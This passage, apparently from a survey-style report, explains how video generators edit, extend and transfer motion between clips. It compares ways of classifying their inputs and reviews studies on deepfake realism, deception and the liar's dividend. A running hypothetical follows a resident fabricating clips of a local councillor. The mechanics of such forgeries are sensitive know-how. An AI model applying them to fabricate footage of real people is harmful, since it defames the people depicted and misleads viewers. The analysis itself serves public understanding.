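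On a benchmark from *OpenVE-3M* (2025), Kiwi-Edit scored 3.11 overall and the first version of Runway's Aleph scored 3.49. The gap was much wider for removing objects, where Kiwi-Edit scored 2.69 and Aleph scored 4.16. Lin and colleagues give the previous best score for an open model as 2.50, but their table lists another open model, UniVideo, at 3.02, so Kiwi-Edit improved on the previous best by only 0.09.

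These marks came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they depend on which model does the judging. On a wider set of edits from the same benchmark, two other models gave Aleph 4.13 and 4.49. Each mark combines how well the video follows the instruction, how consistent it is with the source and how good it looks, so a high total does not guarantee that the rest of the clip stayed the same.

Runway's *Introducing Aleph 2.0 and Edit Studio* (2026) acknowledges that most editing models change more than the user asked, for example by adding cuts or altering objects. It says that Aleph 2.0 changes only what the user wants in clips of up to 30 seconds, but gives no measurements. The user can edit a single frame first, and the model then applies that change to the rest of the clip.

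### Moving one person with another's performance

*Wan-Animate* (Cheng, Gao et al., 2025) uses one model for both motion transfer and replacing a person. The user supplies a picture of one person and a driving video of a performer whose movements the model copies. In animation mode, the person in the picture makes those movements against the picture's own background. In replacement mode, that person takes the performer's place in the driving video.

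The model handles the body and the face separately. A pose estimator reduces the performer's body to a skeleton in each frame, and the system encodes the skeletons as a video and adds them to the noisy latent. Because the skeletons omit facial expressions, the system also crops the performer's face from every frame and compresses it heavily into a short list of numbers. This preserves the expression but removes much of what makes the face recognisable. During training, the team also rescaled the faces, altered their colours and added noise so that the model would not learn to copy the performer's features. The face information enters eight of the transformer's 40 layers.

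The mask determines whether the system animates the person in a picture or puts them in place of the performer in an existing video. In both modes, the picture is added before the clip as an extra frame. In animation mode, all the frames after it are blank. In replacement mode, a segmentation program cuts the performer out of the driving video, and the mask preserves everything around the hole. A LoRA add-on then adjusts the light on the new person, since somebody photographed in sunshine would look out of place in a dim room.

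Replacing a performer with someone of a different size is harder. In animation mode, the system adjusts each limb's length in the skeleton to fit the person in the picture. The team advises against this in replacement mode, because a shortened arm might no longer reach a door handle the performer was holding. Without the adjustment, a new person with a very different build may come out deformed.

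To test the model, the team gave it the first frame of a real video and the movements from the rest, then compared its reconstruction with the original. Wan-Animate scored 0.813 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1. The best of five earlier open systems scored 0.794. Twenty people also compared it with two commercial systems, Runway's Act-Two and ByteDance's DreamActor-M1, and preferred Wan-Animate overall. Both tests used animation mode. For replacement mode, the team published only selected examples, which are weaker evidence.

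Several systems have since overtaken it. The Kling Team's *Kling-MotionControl Technical Report* (2026) compares Kuaishou's own product with its rivals on 150 cases. Viewers rated Kling better or equal 4.00 times as often as worse or equal against Wan-Animate, and 3.44 times as often against ByteDance's Dreamina. For accuracy of movement alone, the ratio against Dreamina was 1.05, so viewers saw little difference in movement and preferred Kling mostly for its picture quality.

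Alibaba's successor, Wan-Animate-2, takes the driving video's tokens directly instead of using a skeleton. In a blind study by Wang and colleagues, viewers preferred it to its predecessor in more than 70 per cent of comparisons and mostly rated it equal to Kling. A lighter version produces 24 frames a second at 400 by 720 pixels on four graphics processors, which is fast enough for a live stream. It works on eight frames, or a third of a second of footage, at a time.

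Replacing a person has also become less dependent on masks. *MoCha* (2026) presents a system that needs a mask on only one frame. In tests for *SCAIL-2* (2026), people preferred a system that uses source tokens over Wan-Animate, which uses masks. Wei and Li (2026) explain in *ReXMo* that segmentation programs often make mistakes in crowds or when one person passes behind another.

Training these newer systems requires pairs of videos in which different people give exactly the same performance. Such pairs hardly exist, so Wei and Li used Wan-Animate to replace the people in real videos. They then trained ReXMo with the artificial clips as input and the real ones as targets, so that it learned to produce real footage. To test the systems, they replaced the person in a video and measured how well each system restored the original. On PSNR, which rises as the restored frames get closer to the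 real ones, the two newest systems were practically level, with ReXMo at 19.91 and SCAIL-2 at 19.89, while Wan-Animate scored 18.85.

### Copying an effect

Effect transfer takes a change over time from an example clip, such as a gradual shift in colour or a body slowly turning to marble, and applies it to another clip. Jones and colleagues built a training set of more than 120,000 examples covering about 1,700 effects. For each example, they took two clips with the same effect. The model received the first clip and the unaltered version of the second, and had to produce the second clip with the effect added. The two clips showed different people and places, so copying the first would not have worked.

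The system places the example beside the input clip in the transformer, which again doubles the number of tokens. Its mask has a value of 1 for frames to keep exactly and 0.5 for frames to change. In comparisons on transformations such as the marble one, people preferred the system's overall result to those of four alternatives 60 to 67 per cent of the time. Keeping the input and applying the effect are hard to combine. A version of VACE guided by depth maps kept more of the input, partly because it applied less of the effect. It scored 0.946 for similarity to the input and 0.623 for similarity to the example, compared with 0.857 and 0.701 for the new system.

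### Face swaps and talking portraits

Older face-swapping programs find the face in each frame, generate another person's face with the same expression and blend it into the original picture. The performer's body, clothes and usually hair remain, so a convincing swap needs a performer who resembles the target. To put the councillor's face into footage of somebody else, the resident would need a woman of similar build with short grey hair. Full replacement doesn't require this resemblance, because the generator also draws the body. Wei and Li point out that facial methods such as DirectSwap are not designed for full replacement.

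An audio-driven portrait is made from a picture and a voice recording, without a performer. The sound determines when the mouth opens and what shapes it makes. Ma and colleagues cite EchoMimic, which aligns points on the face with the speech. Sound contains much less information about the eyes, hands and posture, so the generator has to invent most of their movement. Researchers can measure how well the mouth matches the speech, but a good match does not mean that the person moves as they really would.

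A generator can take a clip of somebody talking and a new soundtrack, then redraw the mouth and keep the rest of the recording. This is video editing, even though the new mouth movements are based on the audio. A talking portrait made from a still image and audio is not video-to-video generation, because it doesn't start from a video.

### Three versions of the councillor's clip

Suppose the resident uses the ten-second recording in three ways. First, an editing model turns the agenda in the councillor's hands into a bundle of banknotes. Next, a generator extends the recording by ten seconds, in which she shouts and throws a chair. Finally, the resident films their own drunken stagger at home and transfers the movement to her, using a frame of the recording as her picture.

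| Operation | What remains authentic | What is invented |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a region | Her face, words and gestures; the room and the people in it; the order of events | The money, its shadow and the parts of her hands around it |
| Extension in time | The first ten seconds | Everything afterwards |
| Motion transfer | Her appearance and the room in the chosen frame; the resident's movements | Her stagger, and any part of her or the room that the frame does not show |

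The edit keeps the most genuine footage and may be the hardest to refute. If a neighbour compares it with the council's webcast, the councillor's jacket, her words and the people behind her will all match, and only a clear view of her hands will expose the change. The extended version departs from the webcast at a definite moment. The motion-transfer version shows the councillor staggering, which she never did, although her appearance and the stagger both come from genuine recordings.

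These descriptions assume the software works as intended. An editor like Kiwi-Edit regenerates the whole clip, so it may also alter her expression or the face of somebody in the back row.

### Cases at the edge

Removing one object from real footage is clearly video-to-video generation, but the amount of generated material varies widely. An object of 100 by 100 pixels covers 2.5 per cent of a 480 by 832 frame. If the software uses a mask and pastes the original pixels back, only about that much is new, plus any shadow or reflection that must also be removed. If it follows a written instruction without a mask, every pixel may be new, even though the two results look alike. The share of new pixels doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed. Runway suggests removing a passer-by or a logo on the wall, but the same tool could remove a weapon or the only witness.

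Upscaling is a less obvious case of generating video from existing video, because the user asks for no change in content. Enlarging a clip from 480 by 270 pixels to 1,920 by 1,080 produces 16 pixels for every one in the source. Conventional software calculates the extra pixels from their neighbours, which gives a smooth but blurred picture. A generator adds detail that is likely given its training data, such as eyelashes or the weave of a coat. Upscaling with a generator therefore belongs in this category, even if every object stays in place. The invented detail does little harm to a holiday film, but it could turn a blurred number plate into a sharp but incorrect one. This makes it hard to decide how to label footage that a generator has only partly made.

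The hardest case is a clip that combines a performer's movements with somebody else's face. In the resident's staggering clip, the driving video shows the resident, and the councillor appears only in a picture. The process is video-to-video for the resident, who may have some claim to the movements, but closer to reference-to-video for the councillor. A viewer told that the clip came from "existing video" might assume that somebody had filmed the councillor staggering, but only the resident was filmed.

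## Systems that take several kinds of input, and rival ways to classify them

The clip of the councillor staggering needs two labels, even though it combines only one picture and one performance. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 50 images, clips and recordings in a single request. A user could upload the still of the councillor, a recording of her voice, the clip of the resident staggering, a photograph of a car park and a film clip with an attractive camera movement. "Text-to-video", "image-to-video" and "video-to-video" each describe only part of such a request.

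Cloudflare's *Seedance 2.5*, a guide for developers using the model through its servers, lists separate fields for a first frame, a last frame, reference images, reference videos and reference audio. The reference videos and the reference audio may each total up to 30 seconds. The prompt is optional if the user supplies at least one reference. A request can therefore consist of a single sound recording, which a division into text, image and video does not cover. According to Civitai's *Seedance video generation*, Seedance 2.0 accepted up to nine images, three clips and three recordings, but could not work from audio alone.

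Users refer to each file by number in the prompt and say how it should be used. In one of ByteDance's examples, three pictures show the performers in a Peking opera scene and a fourth shows the setting. The prompt refers to the pictures with labels such as "@Image 1" and describes what happens in each span of seconds.

Other companies offer similar systems. The Chinese company Sand.ai released MAGI-2 on 25 November. It takes 10 images, five clips and five recordings, and users can state the purpose of each (Yang Liang, *视频生成模型 MAGI-2 正式发布*, 2026). Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, released the same month, takes pictures, audio and clips of up to three seconds. In a demonstration, Google used one photograph of a fashion model and pictures of three outfits to make a 15-second clip of her turning full circle (凤凰网, *谷歌发布Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash视频模型*, 2026). These limits change quickly, and ByteDance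 reportedly plans to release Seedance 3.0 in late December (TechNode, *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December*, 2026).

*ORAV* (2026) compares five systems on 380 tasks, each with two to ten references. Seedance 2.5 came first, with an expected win rate of 68 per cent against a randomly chosen rival. Wan 3.0 reached 35 per cent and Kling's version 3 Omni 30 per cent, though the Kling interface had no field for audio references. MiniMax-H3, third overall, did best on tasks involving speech. An AI judge made the comparisons and agreed with human experts on 86 per cent of those that were not ties.

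### A common format of frames and masks

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *VACE*, fit most visual requests into one format:

V = [T; F; M]

T is the prompt, F is a sequence of frames and M is a sequence of masks of the same size. In these masks, 1 means "generate" and 0 means "keep", the reverse of the convention that Wan uses for first frames. For a clip of 81 frames, the format works like this:

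| Request | Frames | Masks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 81 blank | 81 of ones |
| Picture as a reference | The picture, then 81 blank | One of zeros, then 81 of ones |
| Picture as the first frame | The picture, then 80 blank | One of zeros, then 80 of ones |
| Restyling or motion transfer | 81 from the source, or its poses or depth maps | 81 of ones |
| Editing a region | 81 from the source | 81 with ones only inside the region |

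A reference adds an 82nd frame, which viewers never see. For restyling, the masks mark every pixel for regeneration, but the source frames still guide the model.

The system then splits the frames into two sequences:

F_c = F × M and F_k = F × (1 − M)

F_c contains the pixels that the model should change and F_k those it should keep. A pixel with a value of 0.6 and a mask of 1 becomes 0.6 in F_c and 0 in F_k. A skeleton that guides a person's movement goes entirely into F_c, because it should not appear in the finished clip, while a portrait goes into F_k. Jiang and colleagues consider this separation essential for training because skeletons and photographs look very different. The system compresses both sequences, stacks them with the masks and turns the result into tokens. In one version, copies of some of the transformer's blocks process these tokens and add their output to the original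 network, whose weights stay fixed.

Combining tasks requires no extra components. To put a particular bundle of banknotes into the councillor's hands, the resident would supply a photograph of the notes followed by the 81 frames of the recording. The photograph's mask would be all zeros, and each frame's mask would have ones over her hands. The team trained the model on random combinations of tasks to prepare it for such requests.

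A single model that handles every task can compete with specialised ones. In Jiang and colleagues' image-to-video test, people gave VACE an average rating of 3.24, against 2.92 for the best of three other models. VACE rated higher overall because its video was steadier over time, scoring 4.00 against 2.28, but its picture quality was worse, at 2.54 against 3.19.

The format specifies which pixels to keep, but not what a reference is for. A portrait and a photograph of a car park both become a frame with a mask of zeros. If the user supplies portraits of two people, they can specify only in the prompt which person should take the envelope. The format also cannot represent sound.

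### Numbered references

*VINO* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each input a name, such as "Image 1" or "Video 1". The user can ask for the woman in Image 1 to move like the man in Video 1.

A vision-language model first processes the pictures, clips and prompt together. Its output links the words to the right inputs but loses fine visual detail, so the system also uses a video encoder to compress each picture and clip into more detailed tokens. The transformer receives these tokens along with the noisy grid that will become the new clip. The system puts the same pair of start and end markers around an input's tokens from the vision-language model and its tokens from the video encoder. These markers help the transformer connect "Image 1" in the prompt with the detailed tokens for that image, which makes it less likely to swap two people's faces or put one person's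 coat on the other.

Chen and colleagues built VINO from HunyuanVideo, a text-to-video model, and VINO kept most of HunyuanVideo's original ability. On VBench, a general test of text-to-video quality, VINO scored 82.80, compared with 83.24 for HunyuanVideo.

VINO handles pictures and video but not sound. The system in *UniAVC* (2026) has one transformer for video and another for audio, with connections between them. It adds each reference to the sequence for that reference's medium, and distinguishes it from the output by shifting its position code and adding a learned marker.

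ByteDance says only that Seedance 2.5 has a unified architecture that generates video and audio jointly, so outsiders do not know whether it turns references into tokens as Wan does. If it does, the maximum of 30 pictures would add 46,800 tokens at 480 by 832 pixels, and 30 seconds of reference video would add as many tokens as a 30-second output needs. Together, these references would more than double the sequence and require about five times as many comparisons between tokens, so ByteDance probably compresses the references further or skips some of the comparisons.

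### Five requests under four classifications

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to sorting by medium. Ma and colleagues sort methods by the signals that control them, on the grounds that the type of signal largely determines a system's design. They distinguish methods that accept one signal, several signals or almost any combination, which they call universal. They also use seven classes: structure, identity, image, temporal, audio, other and universal control. Many of the 246 papers they reviewed fit more than one class. Their survey excludes plain text-to-video generation and covers only finer forms of control.

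Wu and colleagues define a task by the information fixed before generation starts. Besides the usual media, they include categories for movement, identity and systems that accept any combination of inputs.

A third approach sorts inputs by role, or what each contributes to the output. *ORAV* has nine roles: subject, prop, scene and style for images; motion, camera movement and visual effects for video; and speech and music for audio. *OmniVBench* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) has five: content, motion, style, structure and narrative. Neither list has a separate role for an exact first frame or for a clip to edit, because both benchmarks test only references. The comparison here needs only four roles: frame, appearance, motion and source to edit.

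Suppose the resident makes five requests. The last is a chain, in which an image model turns a prompt into a picture of an invented mayor and a video model then animates it.

| Request | Medium | Control signal (Ma and colleagues) | Information fixed (Wu and colleagues) | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The still opens a clip in which the councillor tears up a petition | Image | Image | Image | Frame |
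| The still shows her appearance for a scene in a car park | Image | Identity | Image or identity | Appearance |
| The still supplies her appearance and the resident's clip supplies the stagger | Image and video | Identity and structure | Image or identity, and motion | Appearance and motion |
| An editor turns the agenda in the recording into banknotes | Video | No clear class | Video | Source to edit |
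| A prompt produces a picture of an invented mayor, which becomes the first frame | Text, then image | Image, at the video step | Image, at the video step | Frame |

The classifications in the table differ even for a single photograph. Sorting by medium puts the petition and the car park together, but Ma and colleagues separate them. Wu and colleagues' image category covers images used as an initial state and images used as a reference for appearance, so the car park fits both that category and the one for identity. Editing the recording is hard to place in Ma and colleagues' classification because they treat filling in part of a video as a task that control makes possible, not as a type of control.

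Extending a clip has at least three names. Wu and colleagues call it video-to-video, Jiang and colleagues call it masked video-to-video editing, and ByteDance labels its example "R2V", for reference-to-video. Generating the frames between a given first and last frame counts as image-to-video generation under the definitions used here, but Wu and colleagues classify it as video-to-video.

The chain is text-to-video if classified by what the resident supplied, which was only words, and image-to-video if classified by the picture the video model received. A company that runs both the image model and the video model could record the whole chain, but a company that receives only the finished picture sees an ordinary image-to-video request.

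The surveys' broadest categories become less informative as systems improve. Seedance 2.5 could accept all five requests, and Ma and colleagues would classify it as a universal method, while Wu and colleagues would call it any-conditioned. Those labels describe what the system can do, but they do not distinguish the invented mayor from the councillor holding banknotes.

### How well each classification indicates risk

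The medium is the easiest property to observe, because a program can read it from the file type. It also gives a rough indication of risk, since a private person's face is much more likely to enter through a photograph than through a text prompt. But a photograph may show only an object, and a prompt can be enough to produce a famous person's face. Video is even harder to interpret. In Cloudflare's version of Seedance 2.5, the same field accepts clips to guide style or motion, to edit or to extend. A record that someone uploaded a video therefore does not show whether they copied a dance move from it or altered footage of a council meeting.

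Ma and colleagues' identity class directly concerns likeness, while their structure class covers signals such as skeletons, which contain no face. Their scheme is therefore more useful than classifying by medium for systems with one specialised input, but it is less useful for the leading products, which accept nearly every kind of input.

Wu and colleagues' approach focuses on what the input fixes and what the generator has to invent. But the information that the input fixes may be false. The picture of the invented mayor fixes the opening of a clip as firmly as the councillor's still does.

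The question that matters for the councillor is whether the output carries over her likeness or a real event, and classifying inputs by role comes closest to answering it. *ORAV* makes the same point about control: "input modality alone does not specify a reference's intended contribution". The table below lists the main roles, assuming that the generator follows its instructions.

| Input | Role | What the output preserves | What the generator invents |
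|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Description | The kinds of people, things and actions named; sometimes a famous face | Everything else |
| Image | First or last frame | That frame | Movement, and whatever the frame does not show |
| Image | Appearance | The look of a person, object or place | The event, and usually the setting |
| Image | Style | Colours and texture | The content |
| Video | Motion | Movement of a body or camera | The new person's appearance in motion, and often the scene |
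| Video | Source to edit | Everything outside the requested change | The changed part |
| Video | Source to extend | The supplied frames | What comes before or after |
| Audio | Voice | The sound of the voice | The new speech, in words that the prompt may supply |
| Audio | Soundtrack | The words or music, and their timing | The matching face, gestures or scene |

But a reference's role is harder to establish than its medium. The role of a picture is clear if it is uploaded in a first-frame field, but for most references the role depends on the prompt, which may be vague or misleading. A reference may also show several people, and a program that checks only the file cannot tell whose likeness the user wants. *OmniVBench*, for example, includes tasks that require the model to find one person in a group photograph from a description.

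Generators also fail to use references only in their assigned roles. *ORAV* defines each reference's job as a "contract" with five parts: the file, its role, the part of the output it should affect, what the generator should take from it and what it should leave out. A motion clip's contract, for example, may include the movement and exclude the performer and the background. Generators often copied what they should have left out. When the AI judge rejected a clip as unusable, 95 per cent of its explanations mentioned material carried over from a reference. Wan 3.0 replayed the reference recording in nine of the 78 speech tasks where the judge could check, and it sometimes showed a motion clip's original performers and setting. If that happened with the stagger, the resident's face and living room could appear in the clip, although the request used the recording only for its movement.

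An input's role does not show whether the person in it is real, even when the generator follows that role exactly. The invented mayor's picture and the councillor's still both serve as first frames, but only the still puts a real person's likeness in the output. A useful record of a request would include each input's origin as well as its role. For the mayor's picture, that means keeping the prompt that produced it, because the picture alone could pass for a photograph of a real person.

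## Realism and deception

A generated clip is realistic if viewers cannot tell it from camera footage, and it deceives if it leads a viewer to a false belief, either about the clip ("somebody filmed this") or about the world ("the councillor took money"). Either property can occur without the other. A clip of the invented mayor might look exactly like camera footage and mislead nobody, because the resident shows it to friends as a joke. A crude edit of the councillor's recording might mislead a whole street.

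Testing whether people can tell generated images and video from real ones is a better way to measure realism than asking for their opinion. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) notes that earlier studies asked whether a picture looked photorealistic, or whether a camera could have taken it. The wording of such questions can hint at the expected answer. The researchers instead measured how well people separated real pictures from generated ones. In a test with equal numbers of real and generated clips, a score near 50 per cent means that viewers do no better than guessing. The score depends on the viewers and the screen as well as the clip.

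A video doesn't have to be very realistic to deceive people. In 2018 a Flemish socialist party posted a fabricated clip of Donald Trump urging Belgium to withdraw from environmental treaties. As Rini recounts in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), the party said it only wanted to provoke a conversation, but some commenters thought the clip was real, even though many such fakes had visible flaws at the time. Genuine footage can also deceive people if somebody changes its speed or gives it a false caption.

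A clip can do damage even when nobody believes it. Rini quotes a Reddit user who asked for a fake sex video of a Russian regional leader. The user expected everyone to know the video was fake and the leader's reputation to suffer anyway.

### How often viewers can tell

Runway published *The Turing Reel* in January 2026, the same week it launched image-to-video generation for its Gen-4.5 model. Runway took real clips of faces, people in motion, animals, nature and cities from a stock library. It gave the first frame of each clip to Gen-4.5 and kept the first result unedited. It then trimmed the real and generated clips to five seconds and matched their resolution. Each of 1,043 people watched ten real and ten generated clips in random order and judged whether each was real.

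They correctly identified 58.0 per cent of real clips and 56.1 per cent of generated ones, or 57.1 per cent overall. They did best on faces, hands and human actions, at 58 to 65 per cent. On animals and architecture they scored 45 to 47 per cent, which is worse than chance.

Runway counted 99 people, or 9.5 per cent, who got at least 15 of the 20 right, and concluded that over 90 per cent could not reliably tell the difference. Some people would reach that threshold by luck. There are 2²⁰ possible patterns of right and wrong answers, and 21,700 of them contain 15 or more right answers, so for somebody who guesses every time

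P(15 or more) = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021

If everyone guessed, about 22 of the 1,043 people would pass. If everyone instead had the same modest skill and got each clip right with a probability of 0.571, about 83 would pass. The 99 people who passed are therefore not good evidence for a small group of skilled viewers.

Failing the test also does not show that a person cannot tell the difference, because somebody who is right 70 per cent of the time would miss the threshold in 58 per cent of such tests. The average is more informative than the number of people who passed. People were right in 57.1 per cent of 20,860 judgements, which is too far above half to be luck, so the clips contained weak clues.

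According to The Information, Runway devised the test after its own employees began to have trouble telling Gen-4.5's output from real footage. The company had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it sells the model partly on its realism, and it also chose the source clips. But it kept the first result each time instead of picking the best of several, which would have made the model look better.

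In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 36 silent clips of about 8 to 12 seconds. Half were real, and the other half were six text-to-video clips, six image-to-video clips and six outpainted ones. Each group of six had two clips of natural environments, two of historical scenes and two in the style of films. None of the viewers worked with AI, computer graphics or video, and they could replay each clip as often as they liked.

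| Clips | Model | Correct judgements (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-video | LTX Video | 79 |
| Real footage | None | 64 |
| Outpainting | Wan VACE | 49 |
| Text-to-video | Veo 3 | 43 |

Each technique used a different model, so these results don't show whether the image-to-video clips were less convincing because they started from a picture or because of the model that made them. Veo 3 was Google's leading commercial system, while LTX Video is an open model built for speed, which can make five seconds of video in two seconds. Runway's test suggests that the model matters a great deal. Its viewers recognised only 56.1 per cent of the image-to-video clips, against 79 per cent for LTX Video, even though Sarfraz and colleagues had picked the best of several attempts and Runway had not. A fair comparison would use one model, such as VACE, for all three techniques.

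There were also only two clips for each combination of technique and subject, so one poor clip could change a result considerably. For example, viewers recognised 61 per cent of the outpainted environments but 32 per cent of the outpainted historical scenes, and that gap could easily come from the particular clips.

Sarfraz and colleagues also report that viewers tended to assume that clips were generated, but their own averages point slightly the other way. Viewers labelled 36 per cent of the real clips and 57 per cent of the generated clips as generated. Overall, they gave that answer about 46 per cent of the time, although half the clips were generated. The tendency to assume that clips were generated was confined mainly to real footage of natural environments, which viewers judged correctly only 48 per cent of the time.

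In both studies, people knew that some clips were fake and their only task was to spot them, whereas someone scrolling through a phone isn't told to look for fakes. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) cites earlier research in which people were worse at spotting deepfakes on small screens and when they agreed with the content. The councillor's opponents, watching her on their phones, would probably do worse than Runway's volunteers, though her husband might do much better because he knows how she moves.

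### From a realistic clip to a false belief

The usual argument that realistic video is dangerous has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Viewers often cannot tell generated clips from camera footage.
2. They treat footage as evidence that the event it shows took place.
3. Fabricated clips can therefore give them false beliefs.
4. Once people know this, they can dismiss genuine footage as fabricated.

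The two studies support the claim that viewers often cannot tell whether footage is real, at least for short clips. Rini compares photographs with paintings to support the separate claim that viewers treat footage as evidence. Rini once saw a painting of a Greek temple in Sicily and felt that something was wrong with it. A photograph showed that the painter had chosen an impossible viewpoint. A painting depends on the painter's honesty and skill, much as a spoken report depends on the speaker's. We trust the photograph over the painting because it seems to let us see the temple for ourselves.

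Because recordings have this authority, they can settle disputes about what people say. Rini calls them an "epistemic backstop". Richard Nixon denied involvement in the Watergate cover-up for months, until a tape from his own office contradicted him. Even if nobody plays a recording, a person who knows that a phone may have captured an event has a reason to describe it truthfully.

Rini worries more about general distrust of recordings than about people believing any one fake. A politician might call a damaging tape a deepfake, experts might disagree, and the public might split along party lines. After several such disputes, people might treat every recording as just another claim by whoever supplied it. People would then have less reason to tell the truth about public events, because they could dismiss any recording that contradicted them.

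Rini argues that generated video could damage trust in recordings even though Photoshop did not destroy trust in photographs, because moving pictures grip people more than still ones and a forger with a generator can respond to challenges. A second recording that agrees with a doubted one is normally strong evidence, but a generator can supply the second as well. This has become easier since Rini wrote, as Runway's Aleph, for example, can show an existing scene from a new camera angle. Rini also pointed out in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that when Photoshop made photographs weaker evidence, people could fall back on video and audio, and that it was unclear what they could fall back on next.

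Don Fallis makes a more limited claim in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). He argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. A simple way to see this is to use Bayes' rule, which describes how much a clip should change a viewer's mind:

odds after seeing the clip = odds before × P(clip | event) / P(clip | no event)

Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a councillor threw a chair at a meeting, which makes the odds 1 to 99. If she did throw one, there is a 50 per cent chance that a clip of it will reach the neighbour. If she didn't, and fakes are hard to make, the chance that a convincing fake clip will reach him is 1 in 10,000. He is therefore 5,000 times more likely to see such a clip if she threw the chair than if she didn't, and seeing it raises his probability from 1 per cent to 98 per cent. When fakes are easy to make, the chance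 of a false clip might be 1 in 100. The ratio then falls to 50, and the same clip raises his probability only to 34 per cent.

The numbers are invented, but they show how both harms arise from the same change. A neighbour who has not noticed that fakes are now easy to make will still be 98 per cent sure, and a fabricated clip will deceive them. One who has noticed will be only 34 per cent sure, even if the clip is real. Better detection would help both, because only fakes that the viewer cannot recognise lower the ratio.

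*Real Fakes* divides the damage in a similar way. Fakes can create false beliefs, stop people from forming true ones, and weaken the grounds for a true belief so that it no longer counts as knowledge. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* connects this last harm with a well-known thought experiment, in which a driver looks at the only real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts. The driver correctly believes it is a barn, but many philosophers deny that the driver knows this, because the driver would have been wrong about the barn front in the next field. Someone who watches one genuine clip among many convincing fakes is in a similar position.

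How many fakes this takes is disputed. One possible reply is that most people are still unlikely to meet a sophisticated deepfake. The paper argues that the philosopher Duncan Pritchard can't give this reply, because he measures risk by how easily a belief could have been false, not by probability. He does so to explain why someone with a lottery ticket doesn't know that it will lose, however unlikely it is to win. The disagreement matters less for the neighbour, who can use the probabilities to decide what to believe about a chair.

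### Trust in cameras and trust in people

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, rejects the idea that recordings ever let us see events for ourselves. Somebody who watches the news relies on camera operators, editors and broadcasters to follow rules against faking, just as somebody who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it. Viewers trusted recordings because a profession punished those who broke the rules. On this view, deepfakes are further breaches of the same rules, and they make video less reliable without changing what kind of evidence it is.

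He supports this with a history of faked pictures. After the fall of the Paris Commune in 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert staged its atrocities with actors, pasted other people's heads onto them and sold the results as genuine photographs. Film-makers used toy boats to fake naval battles of the Spanish-American War. In 1869 a New York newspaper had already asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Newspapers routinely altered their pictures until journalists, and then photographers, came to treat faking as a disgrace. New technology did little to end the practice.

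The history is a good reason to doubt predictions that all trust in video will collapse, but part of Habgood-Coote's case is out of date. He described the deepfakes of 2022 as mostly unconvincing, and noted that making one required many images of the target and considerable expertise. A generator now needs only one photograph. His argument about rules depends on who distributes the fakes rather than on their quality, because a newspaper risks its reputation if it prints a false picture, while an anonymous account that posts the councillor's clip to a neighbourhood group has no reputation to lose.

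Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, also challenges Rini and Fallis. He uses many Americans' belief that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election to show how widely political misinformation can spread. He argues that deepfakes are not especially well suited to producing believable political misinformation, and that their power to do major harm is "highly conditional" where sophisticated mass media exist. His argument is plausible for a presidential candidate, because dozens of reporters will check a shocking clip within hours. It is less plausible for the councillor, whose one local paper may not have a reporter free to check.

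These objections weaken the argument that realism leads to false belief, but they do not refute it. Realism makes a clip believable, but whether people believe it depends on who sent it, what else they know and what they already think of the person shown.

### When politicians call true reports fake

Awareness of fakes can help somebody who has done wrong, a benefit that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend" in 2019. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

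The participants read or watched a true report of a former politician making an embarrassing or insensitive remark. In four of the experiments, some then read a statement attributed to the politician that falsely called the report misinformation, while the control group read no response. One version of the statement stressed that people can no longer know what is true, and another blamed the politician's opponents. The researchers then asked whether participants would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

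For written reports, the false claim raised support for the politician across four experiments, by 0.17 standard deviations when it appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 when it blamed opponents. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who read no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a false claim. Even supporters of the opposing party became somewhat less hostile.

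Two experiments each tested both versions of the claim against video, and only one of the four tests found an effect. In that test, in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers suggest several possible reasons why this result differed from the first experiment's. People knew more about deepfakes by then, with 8 per cent saying they had never heard of them, down from 22 per cent. The later experiment also took place just after an election and used a different pool of participants.

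In another experiment, which used written reports, the false claim earned more support than an apology and at least as much as a simple denial. Some of the dividend may therefore come from denying the story rather than from claiming that it was faked.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find a liar’s dividend for video. They showed 182 German participants genuine clips of two American politicians slurring their speech, and told them to imagine seeing the clips on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Half then read a statement that the video was a deepfake, and half read an apology. On a scale from 1 to 7, the politicians’ leadership ratings were about 3.0 after the apology, compared with 4.1 and 4.4 after the deepfake claim. People who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think that somebody had manipulated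 the clip.

Apologising means admitting the offence, so the apology may have lowered the ratings more than the lie raised them. The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so it cannot separate the two effects. In the researchers' analysis, the belief that the video was fake explained only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference, or about a sixth. Most of the advantage apparently came from something else, such as not having confessed. The participants were mostly students and had no prior loyalty to either politician.

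The evidence for a liar's dividend is therefore good for written reports but uncertain for video. All these experiments took place no later than early 2024, when few viewers had seen generated clips as realistic as today's. The dividend for video has probably grown since, but showing this would take a new experiment. Neither team found that a false claim lowered trust in the media. Rini predicts a slow loss of trust over many public disputes, and each participant saw only one or two, so this finding is weak evidence against that prediction.

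### What a warning removes

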